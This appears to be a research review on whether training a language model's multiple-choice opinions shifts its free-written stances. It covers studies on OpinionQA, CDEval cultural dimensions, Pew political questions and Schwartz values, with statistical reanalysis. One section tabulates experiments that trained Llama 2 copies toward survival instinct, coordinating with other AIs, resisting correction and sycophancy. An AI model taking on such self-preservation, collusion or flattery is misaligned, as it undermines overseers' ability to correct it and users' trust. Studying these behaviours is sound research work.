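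In tests of GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that requests for writing assistance led to more polarized responses than other requests. The results also suggest that prompts written by a language model get more hedged replies than fixed templates. An essay may therefore sound more committed than a multiple-choice answer because the user asked for a piece of writing, even if the model's underlying lean is the same.

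Osman and colleagues examined 30 posts on which Gemma's three responses disagreed, 90 responses in total. In 22 responses, Gemma agreed or disagreed only weakly or with qualifications. It addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim in ten, and said there was too little information to take a stance in nine. It refused to answer in five, all of them multiple choice. In seven, it judged a person, group or country instead of the proposed action. A model could support a policy in its choice and criticize the politician in its reply without contradicting itself about the policy. Osman and colleagues picked the posts to cover the six most common patterns of disagreement, so these counts do not show how common each cause is overall.

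Many disagreements may be between an answer that takes a side and one that stays neutral. Osman and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned version of Gemma-3-12B chose "neutral" in 22.1 percent of its multiple-choice answers, compared with 3.1 percent for the untuned version. Agreement among the tuned model's five multiple-choice prompts was only 49.5 percent, but it rose to 68.2 percent when the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure".

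The judge makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain the low agreement between Gemma's choices and its texts. In a human check of 35 posts with responses from seven models, the judge had labeled 31 replies and 28 shared comments correctly. If every text had matched its choice, a judge with that accuracy would have found a match in about 89 percent of the replies and 80 percent of the comments. It found matches in only 59.8 and 55.4 percent. A sample of 35 is small, but only three of the judge's labels were wrong in the 30 disagreements that Osman and colleagues examined.

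*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a large general gap. They built a set of about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics, and compared multiple-choice answers with the stance of open answers to the same question. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, were "relatively consistent" between the two formats, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

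Moore and colleagues' results conflict with those of Röttger and colleagues partly because Moore and colleagues measured the distance between two distributions of answers. If a model supports a proposal with probability 0.55 in one format and 0.45 in the other, that distance is tiny, but a count of majority answers records a complete change of side. Averaging over many topics can also hide a smaller group of contentious questions on which the model changes sides. Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent as people, but their human participants answered only paraphrases and related questions, so that comparison does not cover the difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

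The one-third figure from Röttger and colleagues is therefore a poor baseline for a new experiment. It came from two old models and a questionnaire of contentious statements, and a model tested on milder questions might start with far fewer conflicts between its choices and its essays. A study of opinion training needs a baseline measured with its own model, propositions and writing prompts.

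## Reports that free answers did not change

Jo's study appears to be the only one reporting that free answers on disputed policies stayed the same after multiple-choice opinion training, though theses or unpublished experiments may contain others. Jo asked the untrained model the same questions as a baseline, but the test was too small and informal to rule out even complete transfer of the trained opinions to free answers. In a separate project that trained models on lettered answers, open answers barely changed for a few behaviors, such as refusing requests, but that project did not train political stances.

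### How far the choices moved

Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model with about one billion weights, to match the distribution of survey answers in OpinionQA. Jo used 70 percent of the questions for training, 15 percent to pick the best version of the model, and the remaining 15 percent to test it.

Jo measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer probabilities and the public's. This is the least movement of probability that would turn one distribution into the other, with each amount moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels along the answer scale. On the question about spending more on education, a model that always answered "a top priority" would be 0.62 away from the public, because 34.0 percent of its probability would have to move one step, 8.2 percent two steps and 3.9 percent three. On a question with only two options, one step apart, the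 distance is the gap between the model's probability and the public's for either option.

The untrained model's mean distance was 0.22. After training, the mean was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so the model had not merely memorized answers. However, training may have reduced its overconfidence more than it changed which answers it ranked highest. Jo also tried temperature scaling, which changes how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options but not how it ranks them. A single temperature for all questions lowered the mean distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. A separate temperature for each question, chosen using the human answers, lowered it to 0.11, which is closer to the public than the trained model got, without changing the top-ranked answer to any question.

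Suppose the untrained model chose "favor the death penalty" with probability 0.95 and training lowered that to 0.65. The model would match the public much better but still favor the death penalty. This change would not lead it to argue the other side in its written answers, although those answers might become less one-sided.

Jo also trained separate copies on single topics and tested each copy on the others. Distances fell in all but one combination, and some of the largest improvements were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo takes this as a sign that the topics are related. A model that had only become less certain would probably show a similar pattern, because lower certainty reduces the distance on any topic where the model was overconfident.

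### Eight questions, two of them about policy

To check whether the trained model could still respond coherently to unrelated questions, Jo asked both versions eight questions and sampled 100 replies per question from each. Six had nothing to do with policy, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Tell me a joke". The other two asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and on universal healthcare. Jo looked through the replies for general trends and saw "no discernible difference" between the versions.

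That is reasonable evidence that the trained model still wrote normally. It is much weaker evidence about stance, because Jo did not score which side the replies took. The paper also prints none of the replies from the model trained on OpinionQA, so readers cannot judge them for themselves.

The model may have taken no side even before training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model wrote neutral text with several perspectives for all 84 prompts. If Llama-3.2 1B Instruct answered the same way, its replies would have looked balanced both before and after training, even if training had shifted an internal leaning. Jo does not report how often the model's replies took a side before training.

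*The Neutral Mask* also suggests one reason the null result might be real. The left lean that many studies find may come from forcing the model to choose rather than from a political orientation. Opinion training could then change the forced choices without changing the free answers, because they never showed a lean.

The model's size also limits the result. Jo tested only a model with one billion weights, which is very small by current standards, and the connection between choices and prose may be stronger in larger models.

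### What a scored sample could have detected

Suppose a judge had scored whether each reply about the death penalty supported it. The number of replies needed from each version is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the share of supportive replies before training, p₁ the share after it, and p̄ the average of the two. The constants allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change.

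If 10 percent of the untrained replies supported the death penalty, the share would have to rise to about 25 percent for 100 replies per version to be enough:

(1.053 + 0.443)² / 0.15² ≈ 100.

A share that started at 50 percent would have to rise to about 69 percent for the change to be detectable. Pooling the death penalty and healthcare replies would double the sample and make a rise from 10 to 20 percent detectable, but the result would still cover only two policies.

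Jo's training may well have caused a smaller shift than that. The mean distance fell by 0.09, which on a two-option question means the model's probability moved 9 percentage points closer to the public's. If that shift had transferred completely to the written replies, a share of 10 percent would have become 19 percent at most. A scored sample of 100 replies would detect that change only about 44 percent of the time.

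This estimate is rough because many of the questions have more than two options, and the model may have moved further than average on the death penalty or healthcare, for which Jo gives no separate figures. But a shift that only partly transfers to free answers would be even harder to detect. Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent would take nearly 700 replies from each version. Jo also read the replies without counting stances, so only a much larger change is likely to have stood out.

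### Does training on letters leave prose alone?

Jo suggests that free answers did not change because the training affected only the answer letters. Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on almost all the MMLU topics shown, and it was less certain of its answers. So training on letters disturbed the model's answers to other lettered questions, even on unrelated subjects.

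Jo also trained the same model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most common answers in a survey of 100 people. The target answers were words, and this training did change the model's free text. Replies became shorter, about one in three short stories broke off early, and jokes stopped before the punchline. The two trainings used similar numbers of questions, roughly 1,050 from OpinionQA and 870 from *Family Feud*, so the amount of data probably does not explain the difference.

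The effect may come from something other than the use of words, though. The *Family Feud* training also taught the model to produce a marker that ends the answer, and Jo thinks this is why the replies got shorter. The game's questions contain no policy stance that could have carried over. Jo describes changes in length, tone and creativity, and a model's opinions could shift without any of these changing.

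To test the explanation properly, a researcher would train three copies of one model toward the same sides of the same questions, one to answer with letters, one with full sentences and one with short passages of prose. Once the copies' multiple-choice answers had shifted by the same amount, a judge would score their essays. If Jo is right, the essays of the copy trained on letters should change least. If the essays of the copy trained on prose don't change either, the test probably can't detect a shift.

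*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) made a similar comparison with reasoning problems. It rewrote hard open-ended problems in easier formats, trained models on correct worked solutions to the rewritten versions, and tested them on the originals. Accuracy was 11.1 percent after training on questions with four options, 15.5 percent with ten options and 18.9 percent with a fill-in-the-blank format. Transfer improved as models had to produce more of the answer themselves. But even the four-option model trained on written reasoning, so the result does not show what happens when the only target is a letter. Skill at solving problems also may not spread in the same way as an opinion.

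Transfer also depends on how close the test questions are in meaning to the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on free-form liberal and conservative conversations, whose ideological shifts still shrank as the test questions moved further in meaning from those conversations. If training on answer letters leaves free answers unchanged, a comparison with prose training on the same test questions is therefore needed before attributing the result to the letter format. Dierking and colleagues found that free answers did change after one-sided training, but their training targets were full sentences.

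### Models trained to answer A or B

Better evidence on training with answer letters comes from outside politics. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) mainly studied changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. As a comparison, they used SFT to train copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on two-option questions, with the letter A or B as the target. For each of seven behaviors, one copy learned to pick the option that showed the behavior and another learned to pick the opposite.

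They then tested the copies on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions and 50 open prompts per behavior. GPT-4 scored how strongly each open answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for fine-tuning without an added vector. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the option that shows the behavior.

| Behavior | Choice, untrained | Choice, trained toward | Choice, trained against | Text, untrained | Text, trained toward | Text, trained against |
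|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| Accepting correction | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 2.82 | 6.49 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.92 |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.75 | 8.86 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
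| Refusal | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.34 |

Training on single letters can change open answers. For accepting correction, the copy trained toward the behavior and the copy trained against it differ by 0.74 in their choices and by almost five points in their text. The copy trained toward the behavior scored higher in open text for every behavior except sycophancy. Both copies were trained on the same answer format, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Jo's reasoning about letters therefore cannot hold as a general rule, although it might still apply to political opinions or to distribution matching.

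The text usually changed less than the choices. To compare the two, we can express the difference between the two copies' text scores as a fraction of the ten-point scale and divide it by the difference in their choice probabilities. This ratio is 0.66 for accepting correction, 0.51 for coordinating with other AIs, 0.26 for preferring immediate reward, 0.17 for hallucination and 0.10 for refusal. GPT-4's text ratings and choice probabilities are not strictly comparable, so the order of these ratios is more informative than their exact size.

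Refusal came closest to showing no change in written answers. Training against it cut the probability of choosing a refusal from 0.74 to 0.00, but the text score fell only from 4.62 to 4.34, possibly because Llama 2 Chat's earlier safety training still strongly influenced its written replies. For hallucination, the two measures moved slightly in opposite directions. Training against it lowered the probability of choosing the hallucinating option from 0.81 to 0.32, while the text score rose from 3.28 to 3.96. With 50 prompts and a single judge, that rise could be noise.

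Two of the text averages are exactly 0.00. A complete change of behavior could produce that, but so might a model that had started answering open questions with a single letter. The survival result is also odd because training against survival instinct left the choice probability almost unchanged, at 0.35 compared with 0.34, while the text score fell from 4.75 to zero, so a transfer ratio would be meaningless there.

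Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not change in free answers, mostly because the training failed. The copy trained to be sycophantic picked the sycophantic option on only 44 percent of held-out questions, so it had not learned a preference that could carry over to its prose. The copy trained against sycophancy picked the option it was trained to pick 90 percent of the time, but the untrained model's text already scored only 0.58 out of 10 for sycophancy, which left little room for a decrease.

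*Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* (Turner, 2023) reports an earlier run by the same project that gives cleaner evidence on sycophancy. Fine-tuning a single layer of the model gave over 95 percent accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions. Claude 2 judged 8 percent of the untrained model's open answers to be sycophantic, compared with 12.5 percent after training toward sycophancy and 2 percent after training against it. The two trained models therefore differed by at least 90 percentage points in their multiple-choice answers but by only 10.5 points in their open answers, a gap at most about 0.12 times as large.

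The open questions were of a different kind from the multiple-choice questions, which may explain much of the gap between the choice shift and the text shift. One open question was whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress. In a related experiment, the untrained model gave the option that agreed with the user an average probability of 80 percent, compared with a rate of 8 percent in its open answers. Turner attributes that discrepancy to the different questions. A reader also noted in the comments on the post that the percentages were too low to be sure the differences were statistically significant.

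### Sports teams and political ratings

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows a different kind of conflict between answers and prose. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy saw 99 examples that named teams from the American South, and the other saw 98 that named teams from coastal states. The question listed no options, so the models learned from very short free answers, and the training data had no political content.

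Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Nine preregistered questions asked for ratings from 0 to 9 of subjects such as gay marriage, abortion and the two main US parties. Neither copy moved clearly left or right, and the two mostly gave similar answers. Both spread their probability over more ratings than the untrained model, which had put at least 95 percent on one number for eight of the nine questions. The untrained model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, but both copies occasionally rated theirs at 1. Both also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, compared with 5 before training.

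For some of these unusual ratings, Terry placed the rating in the conversation as if the model had just given it, then asked the model to explain it. The untrained model sorted 50 explanations of each rating into five categories: justifications, reversals, contradictions, non-answers and incoherent text. After a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes defended the number, sometimes wrote that it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal copy was incoherent more often and gave fewer justifications even when it made sense.

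The training had not targeted these ratings, so the reversals do not show that a trained rating fails to carry over to prose. Terry also picked the ratings because they were unusual. If a model rates gay marriage at 1 only occasionally, an explanation written afterwards may simply express its more common view. This could happen even if the model's ratings and prose express the same views overall.

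Terry also asked about ratings that matched the untrained model's usual answers, such as 9 for gay marriage and 5 for social welfare. The untrained model almost always justified these ratings. The trained copies again gave a mix of justifications, contradictions and confused replies. This suggests that training had made them less coherent in general, which Terry thinks may also explain their scattered ratings. Terry also raises the possibility that the copies had learned to express opinions in general. The untrained model usually denied having opinions, while every training example stated a preference.

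## Training on one side of cultural questions did move free answers

Jo saw no change in the free answers of a very small model, but Dierking and colleagues found a large one in Llama-3.1. They trained copies of the model to favor one side of everyday cultural questions, using only multiple-choice prompts. When the copies had to explain their view in a few sentences, most of their usable answers took the trained side. Multiple-choice training can therefore change the views a model expresses in prose, although these answers were short and were not about political disputes.

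### Six cultural dimensions, twelve copies

For *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which research students in their group checked and revised. Each question has two options, one for each end of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions are those Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
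|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Defer to a team leader's judgment | Defend your own view against the leader's |
| Individualism | Put personal choice first | Put the group first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Fix a trip's itinerary in advance | Leave travel plans open |
| Achievement | Value career standing and earnings | Value relationships and work-life balance |
| Long-term orientation | Give future rewards priority | Give traditions and immediate benefits priority |
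| Indulgence | Welcome recreation for its enjoyment | Curb recreation that seems excessive |

The questions cover seven domains, including education, lifestyle and the arts. Dierking and colleagues kept two domains, work and family, out of training, along with a third of the questions from the other five. That left 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. Holding out whole domains is a demanding test because a model's preference on the same cultural dimension can vary with the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on CDEval, it chose the uncertainty-avoiding option about 27 percent of the time on family questions and 59 percent of the time on wellness questions.

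Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of the model toward each end of each dimension, twelve copies in all. They trained each copy on 219 to 254 questions, each in both display orders, for three passes through the set. With one question per update, this took 1,314 to 1,524 updates. The training targets were full option sentences, while the multiple-choice test used letters.

For the free answers, the researchers asked the questions without the options. A stance judge, the language model GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 were the two ends of the dimension. A 4 meant that the answer gave both sides real weight or engaged with neither. If an answer described both sides and then committed to one, the judge rated it by the side it chose. The judge also flagged malformed answers, including refusals, repetition and general remarks that never dealt with the situation in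 the question. The researchers left these out of the averages.

The prompt encouraged the model to take a side by telling it to answer from the perspective it would normally take and then asking for "your view". The question alone might have produced more neutral answers. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten questions from each CDEval dimension without options or any request for a view, and about five-sixths of its answers weighed both sides without preferring either.

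### How far the free answers moved

After SFT, the twelve copies of Llama-3.1 picked the trained side on 100 percent of the held-out questions from familiar domains and on 99 percent in each of the two unfamiliar domains. Their free answers also moved toward the trained side. On a scale where 4 is the middle and 7 is always the trained side, the average rose from 4.00 before training to 5.54 after 48 updates, 5.90 after 251 and 6.09 at the end of training, which is about 70 percent of the way from 4 to 7.

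The first 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the training questions, produced almost three-quarters of the final shift in the free answers. The free answers therefore did not change much later than the multiple-choice answers.

The starting value would be 4.00 whichever way the untrained model leaned, so it does not show that the model was neutral. Suppose the model's answers about authority averaged 3 on a scale where 7 means deferring to hierarchy. The copy trained toward deference would start at 3. For the copy trained toward equal standing, Dierking and colleagues flip the scale by subtracting the score from 8, so that copy would start at 5. The two starting values average 4.

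The same arithmetic makes the final figure easier to interpret. If H is the average unflipped score of the copies trained toward the high end and L that of the copies trained toward the low end, the reported score is

(H + 8 − L) / 2.

A score of 6.09 means that two copies of the same starting model ended up, on average, 4.18 points apart (H − L) on a scale six points long.

The experiment had no control-tuned model, but comparing opposing copies serves much of the same purpose, as it did for Weeber and colleagues. An effect of the format alone would have moved H and L together and left the score at 4. A judge that rated every answer half a point too high would not have changed the score either. The shift must therefore come mainly from the difference between the two sets of target answers.

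### Why 100 percent and 70 percent are on different scales

The 100 percent score for choices and the 70 percent score for free answers measure different things, so they can't be compared directly as amounts of transfer. A choice counts for the trained side whenever that side's letter is more probable, whether by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. The 100 percent therefore reflects how often the copies favored the trained side, while the free-answer score also depends on how firmly they favored it.

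If every free answer had taken the trained side and scored 6, the average would have been 6.00, or 67 percent of the distance to the end of the scale. The share of answers on the trained side would still have been 100 percent, the same as for the multiple-choice answers.

The average also sets a lower limit on that share. Answers on the trained side can score at most 7 and all others at most 4, so an average of 6.09 requires at least

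(6.09 − 4) / (7 − 4) ≈ 0.70

of the usable answers to be on the trained side. Somewhere between 70 and 100 percent of them were. Up to 30 percent could have been neutral, or up to 23 percent could have argued mildly for the other side.

Dividing the rise in free answers by the rise in choices gives a rough transfer ratio. The choices started at 50 percent, because each untrained choice counts once for its side and once against it, and rose by 50 points. For the same reason, at most half of the free answers could have been on the trained side at the start, so their share rose by at least 20 points. The ratio is therefore at least 0.4 and could be 1 or more. If both formats are rated from −1 to +1 instead, the choices rose by 1.00 and the free answers by 0.70, for a ratio of 0.70. This comparison is also imperfect, because it treats a narrow choice as a complete one.

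### When the prompt asks for the opposite side

The model's multiple-choice answers differed most from its prose when the researchers told it which side to take. Each prompt described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. For example, a copy trained to defer to a team leader might be told to favor equal standing and question authority. A late checkpoint would typically still choose to defer when given two options, but would usually lean at least somewhat toward speaking up when it wrote an answer without them.

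The table shows how this developed during SFT. The choice column gives the share of held-out questions on which the model followed both the instruction to take the trained side and the instruction to take the opposite side. A score of 7 means fully on the trained side in the no-instruction column, but fully on the opposite side in the last column, where the model was told to take that side.

| Updates | Choices that obeyed both instructions | Free answers, no instruction | Free answers, told to take the opposite side |
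|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

At update 1,314, the copies chose the trained option on almost every question, whatever the instruction said. Their written answers still averaged 4.89, on the requested side of neutral. The difference in scales cannot explain this gap, because the two formats ended up on opposite sides of the midpoint.

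The model also became less likely to argue the side a prompt requested. Its answers averaged 2.28 points above neutral toward the requested side before training, but only 0.89 points by update 1,314. An average this close to neutral could come from many mildly compliant answers or from a mixture of answers that fully complied and answers that argued the opposite side. Answers that supported the trained side on request stayed near the end of the scale, at 6.59 after training.

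With no instruction, the same checkpoint's free answers averaged 6.11 on the trained side, in agreement with its multiple-choice answers. The two differed only when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite view, which changed the free answers but not the choices. The 4.89 is therefore not evidence that trained opinions fail to appear in prose.

One possible explanation is that the models learned to pick the trained side only when the prompt lists options. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes an extreme version of such a habit, in which a model trained for 300 steps on a task with only the answers "True" and "False" gave one of those two words in 90 percent of its replies to trivia questions. The copies of Llama-3.1 could still write prose, so any such habit was much narrower.

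Another test by Dierking and colleagues fits this explanation. They described one end of a dimension and asked the model which of two options expressed it, rather than which option it preferred. The untrained model identified the right option for both ends on 76 percent of the questions, and the trained copies did so on 11 percent. Yet copies that failed this test could often write in favor of the opposite side, which suggests that they still had some understanding of it.

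The training must have done more than teach a habit specific to the multiple-choice format, because such a habit would have left the uninstructed prose unchanged. It probably produced both a general lean, which also appeared in prose, and an especially rigid response to listed options. The instructions may have contributed too. In the multiple-choice version, the model had to select the option that best matched a principle, while in the free version it had to write as though the view were its own long-held one. The second instruction may be easier to follow.

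The choice results are also less reliable in three of the twelve copies, where the two answer letters together had almost no probability by the end of training, so the choice depended on which of two tiny numbers was larger. The main contrast still holds, because in the six copies where the letters kept at least 0.80 of the probability, the model followed both instructions on at most 0.9 percent of the questions.

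Further training largely reversed the loss. Dierking and colleagues trained the finished copies only on matching options to descriptions. Afterwards, the copies followed both instructions on 95 percent of the questions when choosing options, and they followed them better in free answers than before any training, at 6.63 compared with 6.28. Without an instruction, they still chose the originally trained side 90 percent of the time, and their free answers still averaged 5.44. The extra training also used only listed options, so it is a second case of multiple-choice training changing free answers. The writing got somewhat worse, with 13 percent of the free answers malformed on average and 79 percent in the worst copy.

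### Stronger reward training moved the prose further

With SFT, the only way to apply more pressure was to train for longer. With RLHF, raising β also adds pressure by giving the reward more influence. Dierking and colleagues trained twelve separate copies of Llama-3.1 at each of eight values of β. The table shows the results for three of these values at the end of training.

| β | Trained side chosen, letters | Trained side chosen, full sentences | Free-answer score | Malformed free answers |
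|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 58% | 4.42 | 7% |
| 50 | 90% | 89% | 5.50 | 14% |
| 1000 | 92% | 97% | 6.16 | 33% |

Weak training (β = 5) didn't move either format much. Most copies kept the side that the untrained model already preferred, even when the reward favored the other one. At β = 50, the letter choices had almost reached their maximum, but the free answers had moved only halfway to the end of the scale. Raising β to 1000 hardly changed the letter choices but moved the free answers up by another 0.66 points.

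Part of that last increase may be due to missing answers, because the judge rejected a third of the free answers at β = 1000 and the score covers only the rest. If we count every malformed answer as neutral, the three scores become roughly 4.39, 5.29 and 5.45, and the gain from β = 50 to β = 1000 shrinks from 0.66 to 0.16. The free answers still moved much further at β = 50 than at β = 5, but it is uncertain whether the strongest setting added anything.

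Malformed answers did not increase steadily with β. They made up 31 percent of answers at β = 10, 9 percent at β = 100 and 34 percent at β = 500, so something other than reward pressure must have contributed to the damage. The letter choices were also less secure than after SFT, because the two letters together received only about 0.41 of the probability at all three strengths in the table.

Obedience to instructions followed a different pattern from the default stance. Free answers to requests for either side scored an average of 6.28 before training and between 4.30 and 5.50 at the end, across the β settings. The lowest scores came from weak settings (4.31 at β = 10), while the strongest setting ended at 5.38. Dierking and colleagues conclude that this loss depended on the length of training and not on β. But at β = 10, so many answers were malformed that a general decline in the model's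 writing could explain some of the loss.

The researchers also varied how much the imaginary annotators behind the reward model agreed. At β = 1000, the copies chose the trained side on 92 percent of the questions when all the preferences favored that side, on 93 percent when three-quarters did, and on 70 percent when 55 percent did. So a clear majority in the preference data was enough to make the choices one-sided. The researchers report only multiple-choice results for the divided annotators, so we don't know whether the prose became equally one-sided.

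### Evidence from other models, and from training on prose

Nearly all the free-answer results come from Llama-3.1. Dierking and colleagues also ran SFT on Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, and both models then chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. They give no free-answer scores for Gemma-4.

For GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers took a fixed sample of 75 free answers at each checkpoint and had a language model score them blind. Every prompt in the sample asked for the side opposite to the trained one. The answers mostly complied until the last two checkpoints, after the second and third passes through the data, when compliance declined. Llama-3.1 showed a similar late decline, but we can't tell from these scores what GPT-4.1 mini would write without an instruction. The researchers tried DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, where it shifted choices almost completely to the trained side at every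 strength, but they have no scores for uninstructed prose there either.

A separate experiment in the same paper shows transfer in the other direction, from written answers to multiple-choice ones. Dierking and colleagues trained a related model, Llama3-8B-SFT, on CDEval questions without options, using a reward model to score its written answers. One run rewarded answers that favored achievement. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the achievement option rose from 43 percent at the first saved checkpoint to 97 percent at the end. In a second run, which rewarded indulgence, the average probability of the indulgence option rose from 82 to 91 percent. These runs were designed to test a method for keeping a chosen mix of views on another dimension, not to measure transfer. Still, the size of the shifts suggests that the model's writing and choices draw at least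 partly on the same leanings.

### From travel plans to political essays

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with political and religious questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They kept political questions on which more than 65 percent of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65 percent of very conservative Republicans took the other. This gave 719 questions, and a similar comparison of atheists and Protestants gave 97 religious ones. After training, the copies chose the trained group's side on 93 percent of the held-out political questions and 89 percent of the religious ones. Both percentages come from the probabilities of answer letters, and this part of the study did not measure free text.

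Political essays may not shift as the cultural answers did. Earlier training in neutrality could keep an essay on the death penalty from taking a side even after the model's multiple-choice answers had shifted, whereas few developers would train a model to stay neutral about holiday itineraries. But the Pew result shows that one-sided training can move multiple-choice answers almost as far on political questions as on cultural ones, so an essay would have a large shift to reflect.

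The answers were only a few sentences long, which left little room for counterarguments, and the prompt had already asked for a view. The judge accepted any real attempt at the question, "however short", and rated only the position taken, so a trained copy could have earned a 7 with a single sentence that resembled one of the options. The scores do not measure whether the model could develop the trained view into an argument.

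Dierking and colleagues do not report checking the judge's ratings against human ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did such a check and found that the combined score of three judge models was within one point of the human score on 95 percent of the texts, on a five-point scale. Judging errors alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the 4.18-point difference between the opposing copies. The check is weaker support for smaller differences, especially since it involved a different judge, scale and subject.

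### One run per setting, one answer per question

The researchers sampled one free answer to each question under each condition, which is enough to compare averages. Each copy answered between 233 and 276 held-out questions, so even if the scores had been as scattered as the scale allows, sampling chance would rarely move the twelve-copy average by more than about 0.1. A shift of 2.09 is far larger than that, while the difference between 6.11 and 6.09 is small enough to be chance. But a single answer cannot show whether a copy would always take the same side of a given question or would sometimes argue for the other.

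A more serious limitation is that each combination of dimension, side and setting had only one training run, and chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, can affect the outcome. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech recognition training runs differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on recordings from another source. The run with the best score on the first set had the worst on the second.

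Repeated runs could all reach 100 percent on the multiple-choice questions and still differ considerably in their free answers, as those speech models did on the second set of recordings. The main SFT result is fairly robust to this because it averages twelve runs on six subjects. Comparisons between neighboring values of β and claims about any single dimension are less reliable. Repeating the training on one dimension with several seeds, and scoring the free answers each time, would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

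## Trained ratings and choices tested on moral judgments and self-descriptions

Dierking and colleagues trained models to produce full sentences, whereas Nie and colleagues trained theirs to produce a single digit, a rating from 1 to 6. The models trained on ratings still judged other people's conflicts somewhat differently afterwards. In other work, models that had learned only to pick risky or safe options later described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. Training on ratings and choices can therefore affect quite different tasks. But the models mostly answered with verdicts, single words and numbers, so these results don't show whether the effects would appear in essays.

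### Lowering the rating of one value

Nie and colleagues wrote 594 short statements, each expressing one of the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For example, "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them" expresses achievement. They combined the statements with several wordings of the rating request to make 16,000 examples. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with only that value's ratings lowered to 1 and compared it with the control-tuned model.

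They did this with Falcon3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On new statements about the lowered value, the average rating fell by 2.26, 2.39 and 2.57 points, respectively. Ratings of the other values moved by only 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points, so the training was fairly well targeted. When hedonism was the lowered value, however, its ratings did not fall in Falcon3 and fell by only 0.30 points in Qwen3 and 0.58 in Llama, possibly because it had the fewest statements.

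### Judging who is at fault

The main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value most central to the conflict and predicted the verdicts of someone who holds that value strongly and someone who holds it weakly. In one example, the poster recently got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a close friend who is struggling. Someone who cares a lot about security would probably say the poster is not at fault, while someone who cares little about it would blame the poster. Lowering a model's Security ratings should therefore make it more likely to blame the poster.

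These labels are debatable, so two people rated how reasonable 290 of them were on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.10 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the expected verdicts.

The models did not write their judgments. Nie and colleagues calculated the probability of three fixed verdicts (at fault, not at fault and neutral) and rescaled them to sum to one. They then calculated the probability gain:

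PG = Σᵥ wᵥ · (pᵥ,trained − pᵥ,control),

where v runs over the three verdicts. The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who holds the value weakly, −1 for the one expected from someone who holds it strongly, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict.

Suppose the control-tuned model gives "not at fault" a probability of 0.70 in the loan example, "neutral" 0.10 and "at fault" 0.20. The copy with lowered Security ratings gives 0.60, 0.12 and 0.28. The gain is 0.08 + 0.5 · 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.19, or 19 percent, although "not at fault" is still the most likely verdict for both copies. The score can reach 200 percent because each percentage point that moves directly from one verdict to its opposite counts twice.

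The table shows the gains for the seven values with enough posts. Positive numbers are in the expected direction.

| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51% | 25.62% | 8.72% |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66% | 19.21% | 39.58% |
| Power | 243 | −0.87% | 7.43% | 5.35% |
| Security | 500 | 10.64% | 12.35% | 60.66% |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
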